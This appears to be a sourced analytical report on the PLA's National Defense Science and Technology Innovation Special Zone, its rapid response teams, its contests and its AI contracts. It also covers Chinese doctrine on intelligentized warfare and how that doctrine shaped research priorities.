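# Artificial intelligence and unmanned systems projects in China's National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Special Zone

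## What the Special Zone is and who runs it

The National Defense Science and Technology Innovation Special Zone (国防科技创新特区) is a research funding programme of the Chinese military, not a place. Its name seems to borrow the idea of special economic zones (also called 特区) such as Shenzhen, where officials let firms work outside many of the ordinary rules. The programme belongs to the Science and Technology Commission (the S&T Commission) of the Central Military Commission, the Party and state body that commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Some of the programme's work concerns artificial intelligence and unmanned vehicles, but the S&T Commission publishes no full list of projects.

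Much of the programme's purpose follows from military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology, people and money between the civilian economy and the military. Kania (2023), in *The Competitive Challenge of Military-Civil Fusion*, her testimony to a US congressional commission, describes a policy that borrows from American practice but extends further, into data, capital and mobilization for war. Yatsuzuka (2021), in *China’s Way for an Innovation-Driven PLA*, a commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, notes that private money pays for a little less than 80% of Chinese research and development. China pursued this policy because its arms industry had long been limited to state-owned firms and the PLA, and the military needed other suppliers if it wanted commercial software or drones.

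Military-civil fusion has only partly opened defence work to private firms. Kania cites an estimate by Chinese experts that 2% of the country's private high-technology firms took part in defence projects as of 2019, mostly in support roles. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined military contracts related to artificial intelligence and found that eleven of the fifteen top contract winners in its data were state-owned enterprises or research institutions with defence ties. A project labelled as military-civil fusion may therefore still go to a traditional defence supplier.

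### The parent commission

Until January 2016, the S&T Commission was a committee inside the General Armament Department, the PLA's former weapons bureaucracy. Xi Jinping's military reform then broke up the department. Marcus Clay, an analyst at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, writes in *The PLA's New Push for Military Technology Innovation* (The Diplomat, 2020) that the committee became one of fifteen first-level organs directly under the Central Military Commission, with a more direct role in advising the military leadership on weapons. (The Party's Central Science and Technology Commission is a different body.) The S&T Commission has a general office, a bureau for strategy and a bureau for innovation. The Innovation Bureau appears to sponsor the Special Zone, though this is Clay's inference.

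China's 2019 defence white paper gives the S&T Commission three duties, which Yatsuzuka summarizes as administering defence science strategy, organizing work on cutting-edge technology, and promoting military-civil fusion in science. Roughly speaking, the S&T Commission looks for technology that might matter later, while the Equipment Development Department, another organ of the Central Military Commission, turns requirements into equipment. The department oversees weapons development and procurement and runs the PLA's main procurement website.

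In practice, the work of the Equipment Development Department and the S&T Commission overlaps. Around April 2020 the Department added a "Rapid Support" page to its website, where firms could propose projects for quick assistance or for converting civilian technology to military use. The S&T Commission was already doing something very similar. Clay thought the timing suggested some coordination but could not establish that the two efforts were connected. So the fact that a Chinese military project seeks fast civilian innovation is not enough to show that it belongs to the S&T Commission, let alone to the Special Zone.

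Two officers have led the S&T Commission since the reform. Liu Guozhi, a lieutenant general and microwave specialist who had commanded China's nuclear test base, headed the old committee and then chaired the new commission until 2021. Zhao Xiaozhe, a vice admiral with a doctorate in systems engineering who had been a deputy director since June 2018, succeeded him.

The Chinese Academy of Engineering expelled Zhao on 17 August 2026. In its report, the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao already called him the S&T Commission's former director and noted his long absence from public view. On 29 October 2026 the Party's Central Committee confirmed a Politburo decision to expel him from the Party, according to the communiqué published by the state news agency Xinhua. The charge was "serious violations of discipline and law", a stock phrase in Chinese disciplinary cases that does not identify any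 programme. The published charge is not evidence that the case involved research money, despite the record of graft in Chinese defence procurement.

### When the Special Zone began

The Special Zone's founding date is uncertain. Clay writes that it has been a crucial part of the S&T Commission's work since 2018, but it may have been created earlier. The commission took its present form in January 2016, so the programme almost certainly did not belong to the current commission before then.

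In August 2017 the Chinese authorities released *“十三五”科技军民融合发展专项规划*, the plan for military-civil fusion in science and technology up to 2020, which comes close to describing the Special Zone without naming it. The plan cites weak central planning, poor coordination between departments, and blocked channels for moving results between civilian and military users. It calls for exploratory and "disruptive" research in a list of fields that begins with intelligent unmanned systems, and for experiments with new forms of management that would speed civilian technology into military use. The same passage calls for a special military-civil fusion fund for basic research, which would mainly support defence projects and help turn civilian results to military use. The plan does not link this fund to the Special Zone, and it gives little basis for treating it as the Special Zone's founding document.

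The Special Zone's name was appearing in public contest notices by December 2019. The evidence fits a start date between 2016 and 2018 but does not narrow it further.

### How ideas and projects come in

The best documented channel is the rapid response team (快速响应小组), an office that looks for commercial technology with military uses. In *Rapid Innovation with Chinese Characteristics*, de La Bruyère (2021) dates the first team, in Shenzhen, to 2018. Kania gives 2017, but the launch report in her notes is from March 2018, so the later date seems more reliable. Teams in Chongqing and Dalian followed. Kania also lists one in Shaanxi province. Northwestern Polytechnical University's staff page, *核心成员* ("core members"), supports this, since it lists a missile and aircraft designer at the university who sits on the expert group of the military's Shaanxi team.

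Each team starts by monitoring the market, which includes monthly field research. When it has a military need to fill, it publishes a request for a technical solution. Solutions are usually due in 6 to 12 months, which is very short for weapons development and limits the teams to technology that mostly exists already. The teams worked even faster during the COVID-19 outbreak, when a February 2020 request for a drone to operate in epidemic areas set a five-day deadline. They also hold demonstrations where officers can meet companies and investors. De La Bruyère counted at least 57 requests and six contests between 2018 and 2020.

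The notices for four of those six contests, the earliest in December 2019, list the Special Zone's own expert group as a co-organizer alongside various universities, institutes and state-owned arms companies. The group's membership is not public, and neither is whether its members choose projects for funding or only give advice.

In April 2020 the Special Zone began inviting less mature ideas through a call for "Spark Topics" (火花课题). According to Clay, proposals had to be innovative, have disruptive potential and meet basic standards of research integrity. The call defined an idea as potentially disruptive if it could "seize the S&T high ground", had key military applications, or could lead to a revolutionary change in how forces fight. These criteria are broad enough to admit almost any ambitious proposal, so much must depend on the reviewers. The programme also set up an office to receive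 such proposals routinely in Beijing's Haidian district, home to many of the capital's universities and technology companies.

The S&T Commission held its first open house for defence innovation in Beijing on 12 September 2020. It had invited ideas from the public online and by post beforehand, and accepted 755 as valid submissions. At the event, 44 representatives of military and civilian universities, research institutes and technology companies met the Commission's leaders, who told their own offices what to follow up. The organizers favoured younger researchers and organizations from outside the traditional arms industry, and their preferred topics included "intelligent" military technology and new weapon concepts. They planned to repeat the event every month. None of these figures is a count of funded projects, and the 755 ideas should not be credited to the Special Zone, because the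 S&T Commission as a whole held the event.

### Who manages it

Sources differ on who runs the Special Zone. Clay states that the rapid response group leads and manages the programme, with staff from the Central Military Commission and the Shenzhen government. The contest notices that de La Bruyère collected suggest otherwise. They list the Special Zone's expert group next to the rapid response team as an additional organizer, in the same column as outside universities and companies. An office would not normally list part of its own programme that way.

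The Special Zone and the rapid response teams seem likely to be sister channels under the S&T Commission that share contests and perhaps some staff. This is an inference from a handful of notices, and an organization chart could overturn it. The two accounts could also be reconciled if a rapid response team handled the administration while a separate panel of experts judged the science, with both putting their names to a contest. That seems less likely because the teams exist to get commercial products delivered within a year, and an office partly staffed by a city government would be an odd manager for a national programme of speculative research. De La Bruyère also judges the teams to be relatively small in funding, employees and projects. For now, a request from a rapid response team is evidence about the S&T Commission's interests, but about the Special Zone only if it names the Special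 Zone.

### The comparison with DARPA

Writers on the Chinese military often compare the Special Zone to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US agency that funds risky research by outside teams. When the comparison became common in 2017, it referred to a different body, the Military Science Research Steering Committee. The Diplomat (2017) reported that this new agency was modelled on DARPA and would report directly to the Central Military Commission and work alongside the S&T Commission. Yatsuzuka explains that the committee's published task is to guide research at the PLA's own academy and universities, which is not much like DARPA's role either.

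Not all Chinese specialists wanted to copy DARPA. Yu Chuanxin of the PLA's Academy of Military Science and his co-authors studied the agency and found weaknesses, including a poor match with the needs of the separate services and difficulty handing technology over. They concluded that China need not imitate it exactly. *Enlightenment of Disruptive Technological Innovation of DARPA*, a Chinese paper from 2018, reviews the many attempts to copy the agency and argues that its structure and procedures matter less to its success than a "special zone" for managing innovation outside the normal system. This wording matches the programme's name and explains why a fund might be called a zone, which suggests a link but does not prove that the S&T Commission designed the Special Zone on this reasoning.

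The Special Zone resembles DARPA in its aims, since both seek out disruptive ideas with military uses, but it may not operate the same way. DARPA recruits its project managers openly and puts them in charge of research in their fields. The S&T Commission advertised for civilian researchers in 2021, but nothing public indicates that anyone in the Special Zone has a DARPA manager's authority. Clay writes that the S&T Commission lacks DARPA's "vision and research prowess". The rapid response teams have a closer American counterpart in the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, and both de La Bruyère and Kania make that comparison.

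The Special Zone has no public budget or staff count, whereas DARPA publishes its budget. Even the total spent on Chinese military research is uncertain. The Star (2026) reports outside estimates of US$20 billion to US$50 billion a year, or 5 to 10% of defence spending. Those two ranges are consistent only if China spends about US$400 billion to US$500 billion a year on defence. These figures don't show what share goes to the S&T Commission, let alone to the Special Zone.

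A researcher's page at China University of Mining and Technology lists a one-year applied research project funded by the S&T Commission and approved on 1 December 2025. So the Commission was still funding university research nearly ten years after the reform, but the entry does not mention the Special Zone.

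## How the idea of intelligentized warfare shaped research priorities

Outsiders usually infer the S&T Commission's research priorities from PLA doctrine. The central idea is intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), in which artificial intelligence shapes sensing, command and weapons. PLA writers treat intelligentization as the third stage of modernization. Mechanization gave the forces modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, and informatization connected them through computers and data links. The connected forces now produce more data than officers can use, and PLA writers propose intelligentization as the solution.

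### The texts, from 2016 to 2026

Discussion of intelligentized warfare owed much to a Go match in spring 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017), a study of early PLA thinking about artificial intelligence, describes high-level seminars on the match and a commentary that likened the board to a battlefield. PLA researchers also followed the Third Offset, a Pentagon strategy that relied on artificial intelligence and robotics to preserve the American military lead. They analysed Deep Green, a DARPA programme from the mid-2000s that tried to generate and compare courses of action for commanders. Kania found no formal PLA strategy for artificial intelligence as of late 2017.

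Official endorsement came soon afterwards. China's national plan for artificial intelligence, released in July 2017, listed command decisions, military simulation and defence equipment among its intended uses. That October, Xi Jinping told the 19th Party Congress that the PLA should speed up intelligentization. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study, traces the theme through the 2019 defence white paper, which noted a growing focus on "intelligence" in warfare, and the 14th Five-Year Plan of March 2021, which called for the military to develop all three stages together. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer 2025) argues that the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, published by China's National Defense University, made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict.

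"Codifying" may be too strong a word. A year after that edition, Bassler and Noon wrote in *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (2021) that the PLA had no agreed definition of intelligentization, let alone a formal plan. Bresnick still found no official guidance on the concept in 2024, and he thinks the vagueness is deliberate. In December 2024, Chai Wen-chung and Hsieh Pei-shiue, of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, wrote that the PLA might one day change its strategic guideline from winning "informatized" wars to winning "intelligentized" ones. This suggests that the guideline, the most authoritative statement of what the PLA prepares for, had not yet changed. Officers can be taught to expect intelligentized warfare from a university textbook that does not set funding priorities.

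The official vocabulary has since shifted towards "new quality combat power" (新质战斗力). On 7 March 2025, Xi told military delegates to speed its development. The RAND study *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) quotes a PLA general who took this to mean stronger research in emerging fields such as artificial intelligence and big data. Similar language appeared in the Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan and in a commentary by Zhang Youxia, then a vice-chair of the Central Military Commission. Jamestown Foundation's *New Quality Combat Forces Underpin Military Modernization* notes that writers in the official media also warned against measuring modernization by technology, because the PLA still needs people who are technically competent and politically reliable.

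The final outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan, released on 13 March 2026, is more specific. Tang's *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power* compares it with the earlier plans of the Xi era. Unmanned and intelligent warfare, the development of data resources, and "green channels" for bringing civilian technology into the military appear for the first time. Much of the rest repeats older plans, which Tang takes as a sign that earlier reforms fell short.

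### Why PLA writers expect machines to decide battles

Much of the doctrine rests on the advantage of acting faster than the enemy. John Boyd, an American colonel, described combat as a repeated loop in which each side observes, orients itself, decides and acts. The faster side forces the slower one to respond to a situation that has already changed. PLA writers expect software to shorten every step. A March 2021 article on precision strikes (PLA Daily, 2021) describes how unmanned scouts would fill gaps in existing surveillance. Image recognition, language processing and machine learning would then sort the reports, pick out targets and predict their movements. As an example, the article cites the American search for Osama bin Laden, which it credits to big-data analysis.

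Two writers from a PLA air defence brigade, quoted by Wang and colleagues, extend the idea to strikes. In their scheme, commanders issue a live list of targets instead of assigning weapons to them in advance. Software compares the available weapons and the damage each would probably do, then assigns the tasks, much as a delivery app assigns orders. To build this, the PLA would need data fusion (combining reports from different sensors), target recognition and decision support. It would also need good simulations, because it has little recent combat experience to learn from.

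Some PLA theorists expect a battlefield "singularity", a point at which combat moves too fast for human thought. Officers would then supervise machines without approving each action. Kania doubted that the PLA would move to full autonomy soon. Wang and colleagues object on technical grounds that the machine learning of late 2025 suited observation and identification much better than tactical decisions, which require a dependable model of how the world works. If that holds, automation would speed up observation and identification, but decisions would pile up waiting for the commander.

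The case for unmanned forces starts with cost. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (2020), an article on how artificial intelligence changes war, Jia Zifang and Wang Dong argue that artificial intelligence makes individual units more capable and unmanned ones cheaper. Cheaper units, they say, make it possible to replace a fixed hierarchy with a decentralized network that can rearrange itself and is therefore harder to destroy. They add that artificial intelligence also speeds up Boyd's loop. Their conclusion is more modest than the official language, because they expect war to remain "informatized", but with intelligent units as its building blocks.

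In 2024, PLA Major General Zeng Haiqing described swarms of cheap drones, ground vehicles and underwater vehicles that would divide tasks among themselves and saturate an enemy's defences. Such swarms require path planning, formation control, task allocation and radio links that survive jamming. Recent wars added counter-drone systems to this list. In July 2021, PLA Daily drew lessons from Nagorno-Karabakh, where Azerbaijan used reconnaissance, strike and suicide drones against Armenian air defences and ground troops, and Armenia responded with its own drones, mobile counter-drone systems and shoulder-fired missiles. The article treats unmanned and counter-unmanned combat as a pair, so a funder who accepted this view would pay for both.

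Human-machine teams are partly a compromise between speed and control. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, found that PLA writers expect officers and artificial intelligence to share command decisions as a matter of course. This would require better interfaces, training, and software that can explain its recommendations. The PLA also has its own motive, since software might compensate for the "five incapables", its long-standing complaint about officers who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make operational decisions, deploy forces or handle surprises. But Kania points out that commanders in a culture that keeps decisions at the top may be as reluctant to delegate to a machine as to a junior officer.

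On 11 March 2026, Defence Ministry spokesman Jiang Bin objected to letting algorithms decide who lives and dies. He was criticizing the United States, so the remark is weak evidence about how the PLA would use its own systems.

### Liu Guozhi and overtaking on the curve

Liu Guozhi gave the doctrine its best-known slogan in October 2017, while he chaired the S&T Commission. He told the state broadcaster CCTV that intelligentization was a "rare opportunity" for the PLA to "overtake on the curve" (弯道超车), as a driver might use a bend to pass the car in front.

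The PLA came late to the information revolution and spent decades catching up with the United States, and its strategists feared falling a generation behind again. Liu thought artificial intelligence would change how units are organized, how they fight, what equipment they use and how they generate combat power. If he was right, part of the American lead would soon matter less, and a country with a strong artificial intelligence industry could overtake the United States during the transition. He warned that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted". For a research funder, this implies spending less on copying existing American systems and more on risky work that might make them obsolete.

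The metaphor overlooks the possibility that the car in front can also take the bend well, and most of the Chinese experts in Bresnick's study thought the United States was ahead in military artificial intelligence. By contrast, Wang Huaimin, a computer scientist at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, argues in *机械化信息化智能化融合发展的内在逻辑* (2024) that each stage grows out of the one before. The mechanical age produced the computer, and the information age produced artificial intelligence. On this view, a military that has not finished informatization has little to build on. Xi's target for 2020 was only basic mechanization and progress on informatization, so the PLA was starting intelligentization with much of the earlier work unfinished.

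Liu's argument matters more than most because his tenure covered the Special Zone's early years. The Special Zone's criteria for "Spark Topics", which refer to seizing the "high ground", are close to his reasoning, but Xi had already used that phrase about military innovation, and by 2020 it was stock language. The match shows that applicants to the Special Zone had to present their work in these terms, but not that Liu picked the projects or that reviewers turned down useful proposals for not being disruptive enough.

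### Doubts in Chinese journals

Chinese specialists writing in their own journals have been much less confident than the slogans suggest. Bresnick read 130 Chinese articles on military artificial intelligence from 2020 to 2022 and found 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of those, arms industry engineers and researchers 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. One article by Tsinghua University authors said Chinese military intelligentization was still in its infancy, which Bresnick thinks is an overstatement.

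Chinese defense researchers worried a great deal about the lack of usable data. Researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that the military still kept some of its data on paper. China has not fought a war in over four decades, and exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Even real combat data might not help much, since confusion and enemy deception make it hard to label correctly. Proposed remedies included simulated data, partnerships with commercial firms, and methods that learn from small samples or reuse what they learned from a related problem.

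Testing and trust are closely linked. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every possible situation, and the writers complained that China lacked standards even for the tests it could run. A drone that works well alone also needs testing as part of a swarm. Several writers worried that neural networks produce outputs without explanations and that an enemy could fool them with specially designed inputs. They feared that the weapons would strike civilians or friendly troops, and that soldiers would refuse to use them.

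The doubts about networks challenge the basic case for swarms. A remotely piloted drone needs a link to its operator, but members of a swarm must constantly share data with one another, and an enemy will try to jam those links. Long-range communication underwater is nearly impossible. Some authors therefore wanted more autonomy, so that vehicles could operate without contact, while others preferred to spend on 5G and self-organizing networks. These approaches require quite different research, and the doctrine gives no basis for choosing between them.

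Only a few of the articles mentioned domestic chip production, but nearly all the articles appeared before the United States restricted semiconductor exports to China in October 2022, so this is not very reassuring. Two years after the controls, Chai and Hsieh judged that American technology restrictions and other factors would keep China behind in military artificial intelligence in the short term.

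These articles are imperfect evidence of the PLA's weaknesses. Open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, so Bresnick also counted recommendations for future work as signs of a present shortcoming. That is reasonable, but an engineer may recommend more research in his own field simply to get funding.

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 and found that data was still scarce, especially for underwater operations and complex air combat. Researchers were working on synthetic data, common measurement standards and models tuned on small samples. They also had newer worries, such as hallucinations (false outputs presented as fact) and officers who stop looking beyond what the software shows them. In June 2025 the PLA established a university under its Information Support Force. It teaches big data and data links, which may help with the shortage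 of skilled people.

Wang and colleagues found many accounts of units using artificial intelligence in logistics and training, but only conceptual discussion of faster decision loops and cooperating unmanned vehicles. They also cite a January 2026 state television report that researchers at the National University of Defense Technology were testing swarm control on real aircraft, with one operator able to direct more than 200 drones. This is an advance on simulation, but flying in formation and dividing up reconnaissance tasks does not show whether the swarm can withstand jamming.

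Bresnick found that writers often worried that artificial intelligence could start or escalate a war, whereas Wang and colleagues found little attention to escalation or loss of control. Opinion may have changed, but the difference could also come from Bresnick's search terms, which paired artificial intelligence with "deterrence" and "strategic stability" and would naturally bring up articles about escalation.

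### Did doctrine drive the projects?

The 2019 white paper and the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* probably came too late to set the Special Zone's first priorities, so the dates do not fit an account in which the PLA wrote a doctrine and then funded research to match. Kania reported in November 2017 that the PLA was already funding a range of artificial intelligence projects, including through the Equipment Development Department. In August 2017, two months before Xi's speech at the Party congress that endorsed intelligentization, the S&T Commission and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly issued a plan for military-civil fusion that called for intelligent unmanned systems.

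Informal ideas about intelligentized warfare could still have come before the research. PLA writers were discussing AlphaGo and intelligentization in 2016 and 2017, when the S&T Commission was new, and Liu took part in that discussion while running the commission. Because he both promoted the doctrine and oversaw research, it may not be possible to say which led to the other.

American programmes are a serious rival explanation for the PLA's research priorities. Kania found that the PLA's projects matched known American priorities fairly closely, and that the PLA had borrowed terms for human-machine teaming from American writing without always defining them. The S&T Commission also funded a survey of DARPA programmes. In 2024, *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* (Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao), an article on the American military's turn to artificial intelligence, still urged China to watch American strategy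 closely and prepare. Similar priorities don't prove copying, however, since both militaries read much of the same published research. Kania also noticed that the PLA was more interested than the American military in simulation, war-gaming and support for command decisions. The PLA has its own reasons to want these, since it has little combat experience and doubts about its officers.

Commercial supply probably shaped research priorities too. Eastwood (2019) observed in *A Smarter Battlefield?* that most Chinese military research on artificial intelligence concentrated on hardware such as autonomous vehicles, while theorists were still working out what intelligentized operations meant. This is roughly what one would expect if researchers began with what they could already build. China is also a world leader in cheap drones, which suit the short deadlines of the rapid response teams.

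Interest in swarms does little to show whether doctrine, American example or commercial supply shaped research priorities, because PLA doctrine favours swarms, American programmes pursued them and Chinese factories could supply the airframes. Decision support is somewhat more useful for separating these explanations. There is no consumer market for software that plans joint campaigns, so commercial supply explains little of the interest in it, but the American programme Deep Green may still have been the model. Better evidence for the influence of doctrine would be work in a field that neither American programmes nor Chinese firms had pursued first, or a clear rise in funding after a new official text. The S&T Commission has no public budget, so outsiders cannot check for such a rise.

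High-level plans are also "poor indicators" of how artificial intelligence develops in practice, according to CSET, which notes that critics can dismiss public statements as "cheap talk". A plan can name a field without funding it, and a researcher can add "intelligentized" to the title of work already under way.

American programmes probably supplied much of the early list of topics, and commercial drones made some of them cheap to try. Doctrine seems to have mattered more after 2017, when it gave officials a reason to keep funding this work and applicants terms in which to request that funding. The 15th Five-Year Plan may allow a clearer test of doctrine's influence on research priorities. Its March 2026 outline is the first of the Xi era to make data resources a defence priority, and military data is hard to buy commercially. If the S&T Commission's requests now turn towards collecting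 and labelling such data, the evidence for doctrine's influence would be stronger, although Chinese researchers had been asking for the same thing since at least 2020.

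## What published requests, contests and contracts show

The most detailed public record of what the S&T Commission has asked for comes from its rapid response teams. De La Bruyère counted 57 requests and six contests and used them to judge what the Chinese military wants from commercial firms. She co-founded Horizon Advisory, a geopolitical consultancy, and presented the findings on slides under its name. She argues that American officials need more data of this kind, and the firm presumably sells something similar. But she acknowledges the data's limits and does not claim that it represents Chinese military innovation as a whole.

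### What the rapid response teams asked for

De La Bruyère sorted the 63 items once by technology and once by domain, so the rows in the two halves of this table do not correspond.

| Technology | Items | Domain | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy or guidance | 17 | Maritime | 16 |
| Sensing or networks | 17 | Air | 14 |
| Manufacturing | 14 | Energy | 7 |
| Power | 8 | Advanced materials | 6 |
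| Medical | 3 | Ground | 6 |
| Explosives | 2 | Information space | 6 |
| Operations and maintenance | 1 | COVID-19 | 4 |
| Flight | 1 | Electronics and circuits | 4 |
| Total | 63 | Total | 63 |

Autonomy, guidance, sensing and networks account for 34 of the 63 items (54%). By her count, 12 of the 57 requests (21%) concern drones, nine of them aerial and three underwater. Many of the other requests are for components such as motors, cables, solder and toughened glass.

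She does not explain how she searched for the notices or chose between labels, and some of her choices affect the totals. For example, she must have counted a drone for epidemic areas under COVID-19 and not under air. Only six titles mention aerial drones by name, and three of those are about stopping them. Her count of nine must therefore include aircraft that the titles describe in other terms, such as a "hand-thrown micro aircraft".

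Eight of the requests date from 2018, twelve from 2019, and the other 37 from between 7 January and 30 April 2020. The list ends there, a year before she published it, and she does not say whether the teams stopped posting requests or she stopped collecting them. Nearly two-thirds of the requests come from a period of less than four months, so the data cannot show a trend.

Her list gives titles, dates and some delivery times, but almost no performance requirements. An exception is the hand-thrown aircraft requested in January 2020, whose communication module should later be able to connect to a 5G network. On 9 March 2020 the teams asked for ways to detect "low, slow, small" drones in cities, disable them and take over their radio links, each due in 12 months. Later that month they asked for drone software or equipment that could avoid obstacles, due in eight months, and for target recognition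 and tracking, due in 12.

No title mentions a swarm, but several requests were for technology that would be useful for building one. On 20 March 2020 the teams asked for a way for people and machines to navigate in formation underwater, and for an underwater acoustic network whose members can move. An earlier request concerned launching vertical take-off aircraft quickly and in dense groups. The teams may have wanted these for a swarm project, but they could equally have wanted them for divers or ordinary drones.

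### The contests that name the Special Zone

Only four of the 63 items can be tied to the Special Zone by name, all of them contests that its expert group co-organized. The notices for the two earlier contests, on exoskeletons and on processing satellite images, do not list the group.

The December 2019 contest tested how well algorithms recognized ground targets in cluttered urban scenes. The organizers ran the entrants' algorithms on video from real environments and compared the results. They wanted real-time warning of threats around the perimeter of important sites. The Institute of Automation and the National Space Science Center, both part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, helped organize the contest.

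The "Ground Sentinel" contest, announced in January 2020, was closer to police work. Entrants had to analyse surveillance footage to recognize faces, suspicious objects and dangerous behaviour. The organizers gave priority to applicants that had already supported the security systems of national ministries and provinces. De La Bruyère sees the contest as evidence that military-civil fusion serves the control of civilians as well as the armed forces. The preference for experienced security suppliers and the contest's focus on city centres support her reading, although the same software could also be used to guard a military base.

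The third contest tested broadband communication in cities. Teams placed equipment in buildings, across city blocks and in underground passages, and the organizers scored them on video transmission, voice transmission and average delay. Such networks would help unmanned vehicles operate in a city, but the contest description refers to large public activities and does not mention drones.

The fourth was about docking drones in flight, which is difficult because each aircraft disturbs the air around the other. Entrants had to hold a precise course despite the disturbance, find and track the docking point, choose an efficient approach and avoid colliding. The co-organizers included two state-owned arms companies, several universities and an aviation sports school in Datong.

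These contests are good evidence that the Special Zone's experts were interested in machine vision, urban networks and precise drone control, but they do not indicate that the Special Zone funded any particular product. De La Bruyère does not report who won or whether any winner received a contract.

### Where are the algorithms?

De La Bruyère found that advanced algorithms and software "do not feature prominently" in the notices. She suggests that the military may keep such work more secret, that the work may take too long for the teams, or that it may be a lower priority.

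Some of the gap comes from her categories, which have no label for software, so a request for software that recognizes ships in video falls under sensing or autonomy. At least three requests call for automatic target recognition, and three of the six contests were mainly about algorithms for analyzing images. But software for planning and command really is missing. The closest title is an "intelligent human–computer interaction module" from April 2018.

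Secrecy probably explains much of what is missing from the public record. *各类科技项目信息指南*, a guide to research funding that Nanchang Hangkong University posted in May 2022, describes a fund under the "173 Plan", a defence research scheme. The fund had 19 public topics, 295 in class A and 89 in class B, so less than 5% were public. The guide does not define classes A and B, but they were presumably restricted. It lists military artificial intelligence first among the fund's main fields. The guide does not mention the Special Zone, but it puts the rapid response team under the 173 Plan and says that the S&T Commission set it up, so the fund is a fairly close comparison.

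But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese defence bodies do publish some requests for algorithms. SASTIND, the civilian agency that oversees the defence industry, asked universities for research on machine learning and human-computer interaction in its *Project to Strengthen Development of the Defense Technology Industry at the Grassroots* (2018). CSET's translators called the request unusually detailed. In 2025, a national laboratory for swarm coordination (群体协同与自主国家级重点实验室) offered up to 200,000 yuan for algorithms to keep unmanned vehicles in contact during electronic warfare.

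Longer development times also seem to matter. *2022年度共用信息系统装备预研（基础类项目）指南清单（公开项目）*, a public list of early-stage research topics for military information systems, includes an eye-tracking system for soldiers in urban special operations. The system had to measure gaze 30 times a second and carry out at least 90% of commands correctly, with no more than 5% triggered by mistake. The winner would get up to 2 million yuan and 24 months, at least twice as long as a rapid response team usually allows. This kind of research belongs to the Equipment Development Department's system, where judges come from the department's own expert groups under review rules from 2017.

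Low priority is the weakest of the three explanations, at least for the military as a whole. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* found that about 1.9% of public PLA contracts awarded between April and November 2020 concerned artificial intelligence or autonomy. That small share is compatible with high priority because the total is very large and covers all kinds of purchases. The rapid response teams themselves may have cared less about algorithms, since their job was to find products that firms could deliver soon.

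A fourth explanation, which de La Bruyère does not consider, is that contests suit algorithms better than requests do, because the organizers can run every entry on the same data and rank the results. A cable or a motor is easier to order from a specification. If the teams worked this way, algorithms would appear in the contests and hardware in the requests, which is roughly what the notices show.

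### A contest for command software

The best public example of a request for command software is a joint-operations contest hosted by a different part of the military, the Equipment Development Department. *The PLA's AI Competitions* (Marcus Clay, The Diplomat, 2020) describes the contest, whose Chinese name means roughly "stratagem at heart, jointness to win". The National University of Defense Technology and two state-owned arms companies supported it. Clay does not name the Special Zone among the organizers.

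Entrants had to train a program to plan and direct an attack on an island, using a simulation the hosts supplied. The scenario involved a sovereignty dispute over an island "currently occupied by the adversary", which Clay reads as a euphemism for Taiwan. The attacking side, Red in Chinese exercises, had to paralyse the defenders' command system by destroying two command posts. Each side had nearly 100 units of 15 types, including early warning aircraft, bombers, ground radars, air defence missiles and destroyers.

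The program had to coordinate reconnaissance, electronic countermeasures and missile or air strikes, which is much closer to a commander's job than recognizing a vehicle in a video. Unlike a Go player, who can see the whole board, it had to use some of its forces to find the enemy. But a program can win by learning the quirks of a simulator, and a simulated victory shows little about how it would perform against real defences.

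A later CSET survey of PLA competitions, mainly from 2023 to 2025, includes what is almost certainly the same contest under a different translation of its name. CSET says the contest was meant to support research on next-generation "intelligent" planning systems. So the PLA's interest in command software continued after the 2020 contest, but the evidence for this comes from the equipment side.

Other equipment offices also ran contests, so by 2020 an open military contest on artificial intelligence or swarms was not evidence that the Special Zone was involved. The Rocket Force's 2020 competition had five tasks in image recognition and matching, one of them by invitation only. The Air Force had run a drone swarm contest since 2018 and promised the winners priority in its early-stage research. In October 2020 the swarm contest's social media account announced that the state-owned China Electronics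 Technology Group had tested a swarm that could carry out reconnaissance and strikes. Clay thought part of that system might have come from the contest but could not confirm it.

### Tianjin's plan and the contracts that followed

Local governments were also trying to connect companies with military buyers. Tianjin's action plan for 2018 to 2020, which CSET has summarized in English, calls for a platform where local companies could bid for PLA research and production contracts. The city would build it under the guidance of the S&T Commission and the Ministry of Science and Technology. The plan also lists underwater drones, a laboratory for drone data links, and brain-controlled vehicles and sniper rifles. The S&T Commission's guidance applies to the bidding platform, not to the rifles. The plan mentions general sources of money, such as a municipal industry fund, but does not say how Tianjin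 would pay for each goal. CSET's summary does not mention the Special Zone.

Records from later years make it easier to check whether companies from outside the traditional arms industry win such work. CSET examined 2,857 notices of contract awards related to artificial intelligence that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. It found them using keyword searches and language models, and counted anything that supported artificial intelligence or autonomous technology, from vision models to logistics systems. The notices name 1,560 winning organizations, and CSET classified the 338 that won at least two contracts.

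Of those 338, 243 were companies that report no state ownership, which CSET calls nontraditional vendors. They won 764 contracts, more than the state-owned enterprises or the research institutions did, but their contracts were worth an average of $170,048, compared with $747,340 for a state-owned enterprise. Where the notices gave a value, nontraditional vendors received $100.8 million, or 26% of the money that went to the 338 organizations, and state-owned enterprises received 63%. Most of the money still goes to established suppliers, which also hold eleven of the top 15 places by number of contracts.

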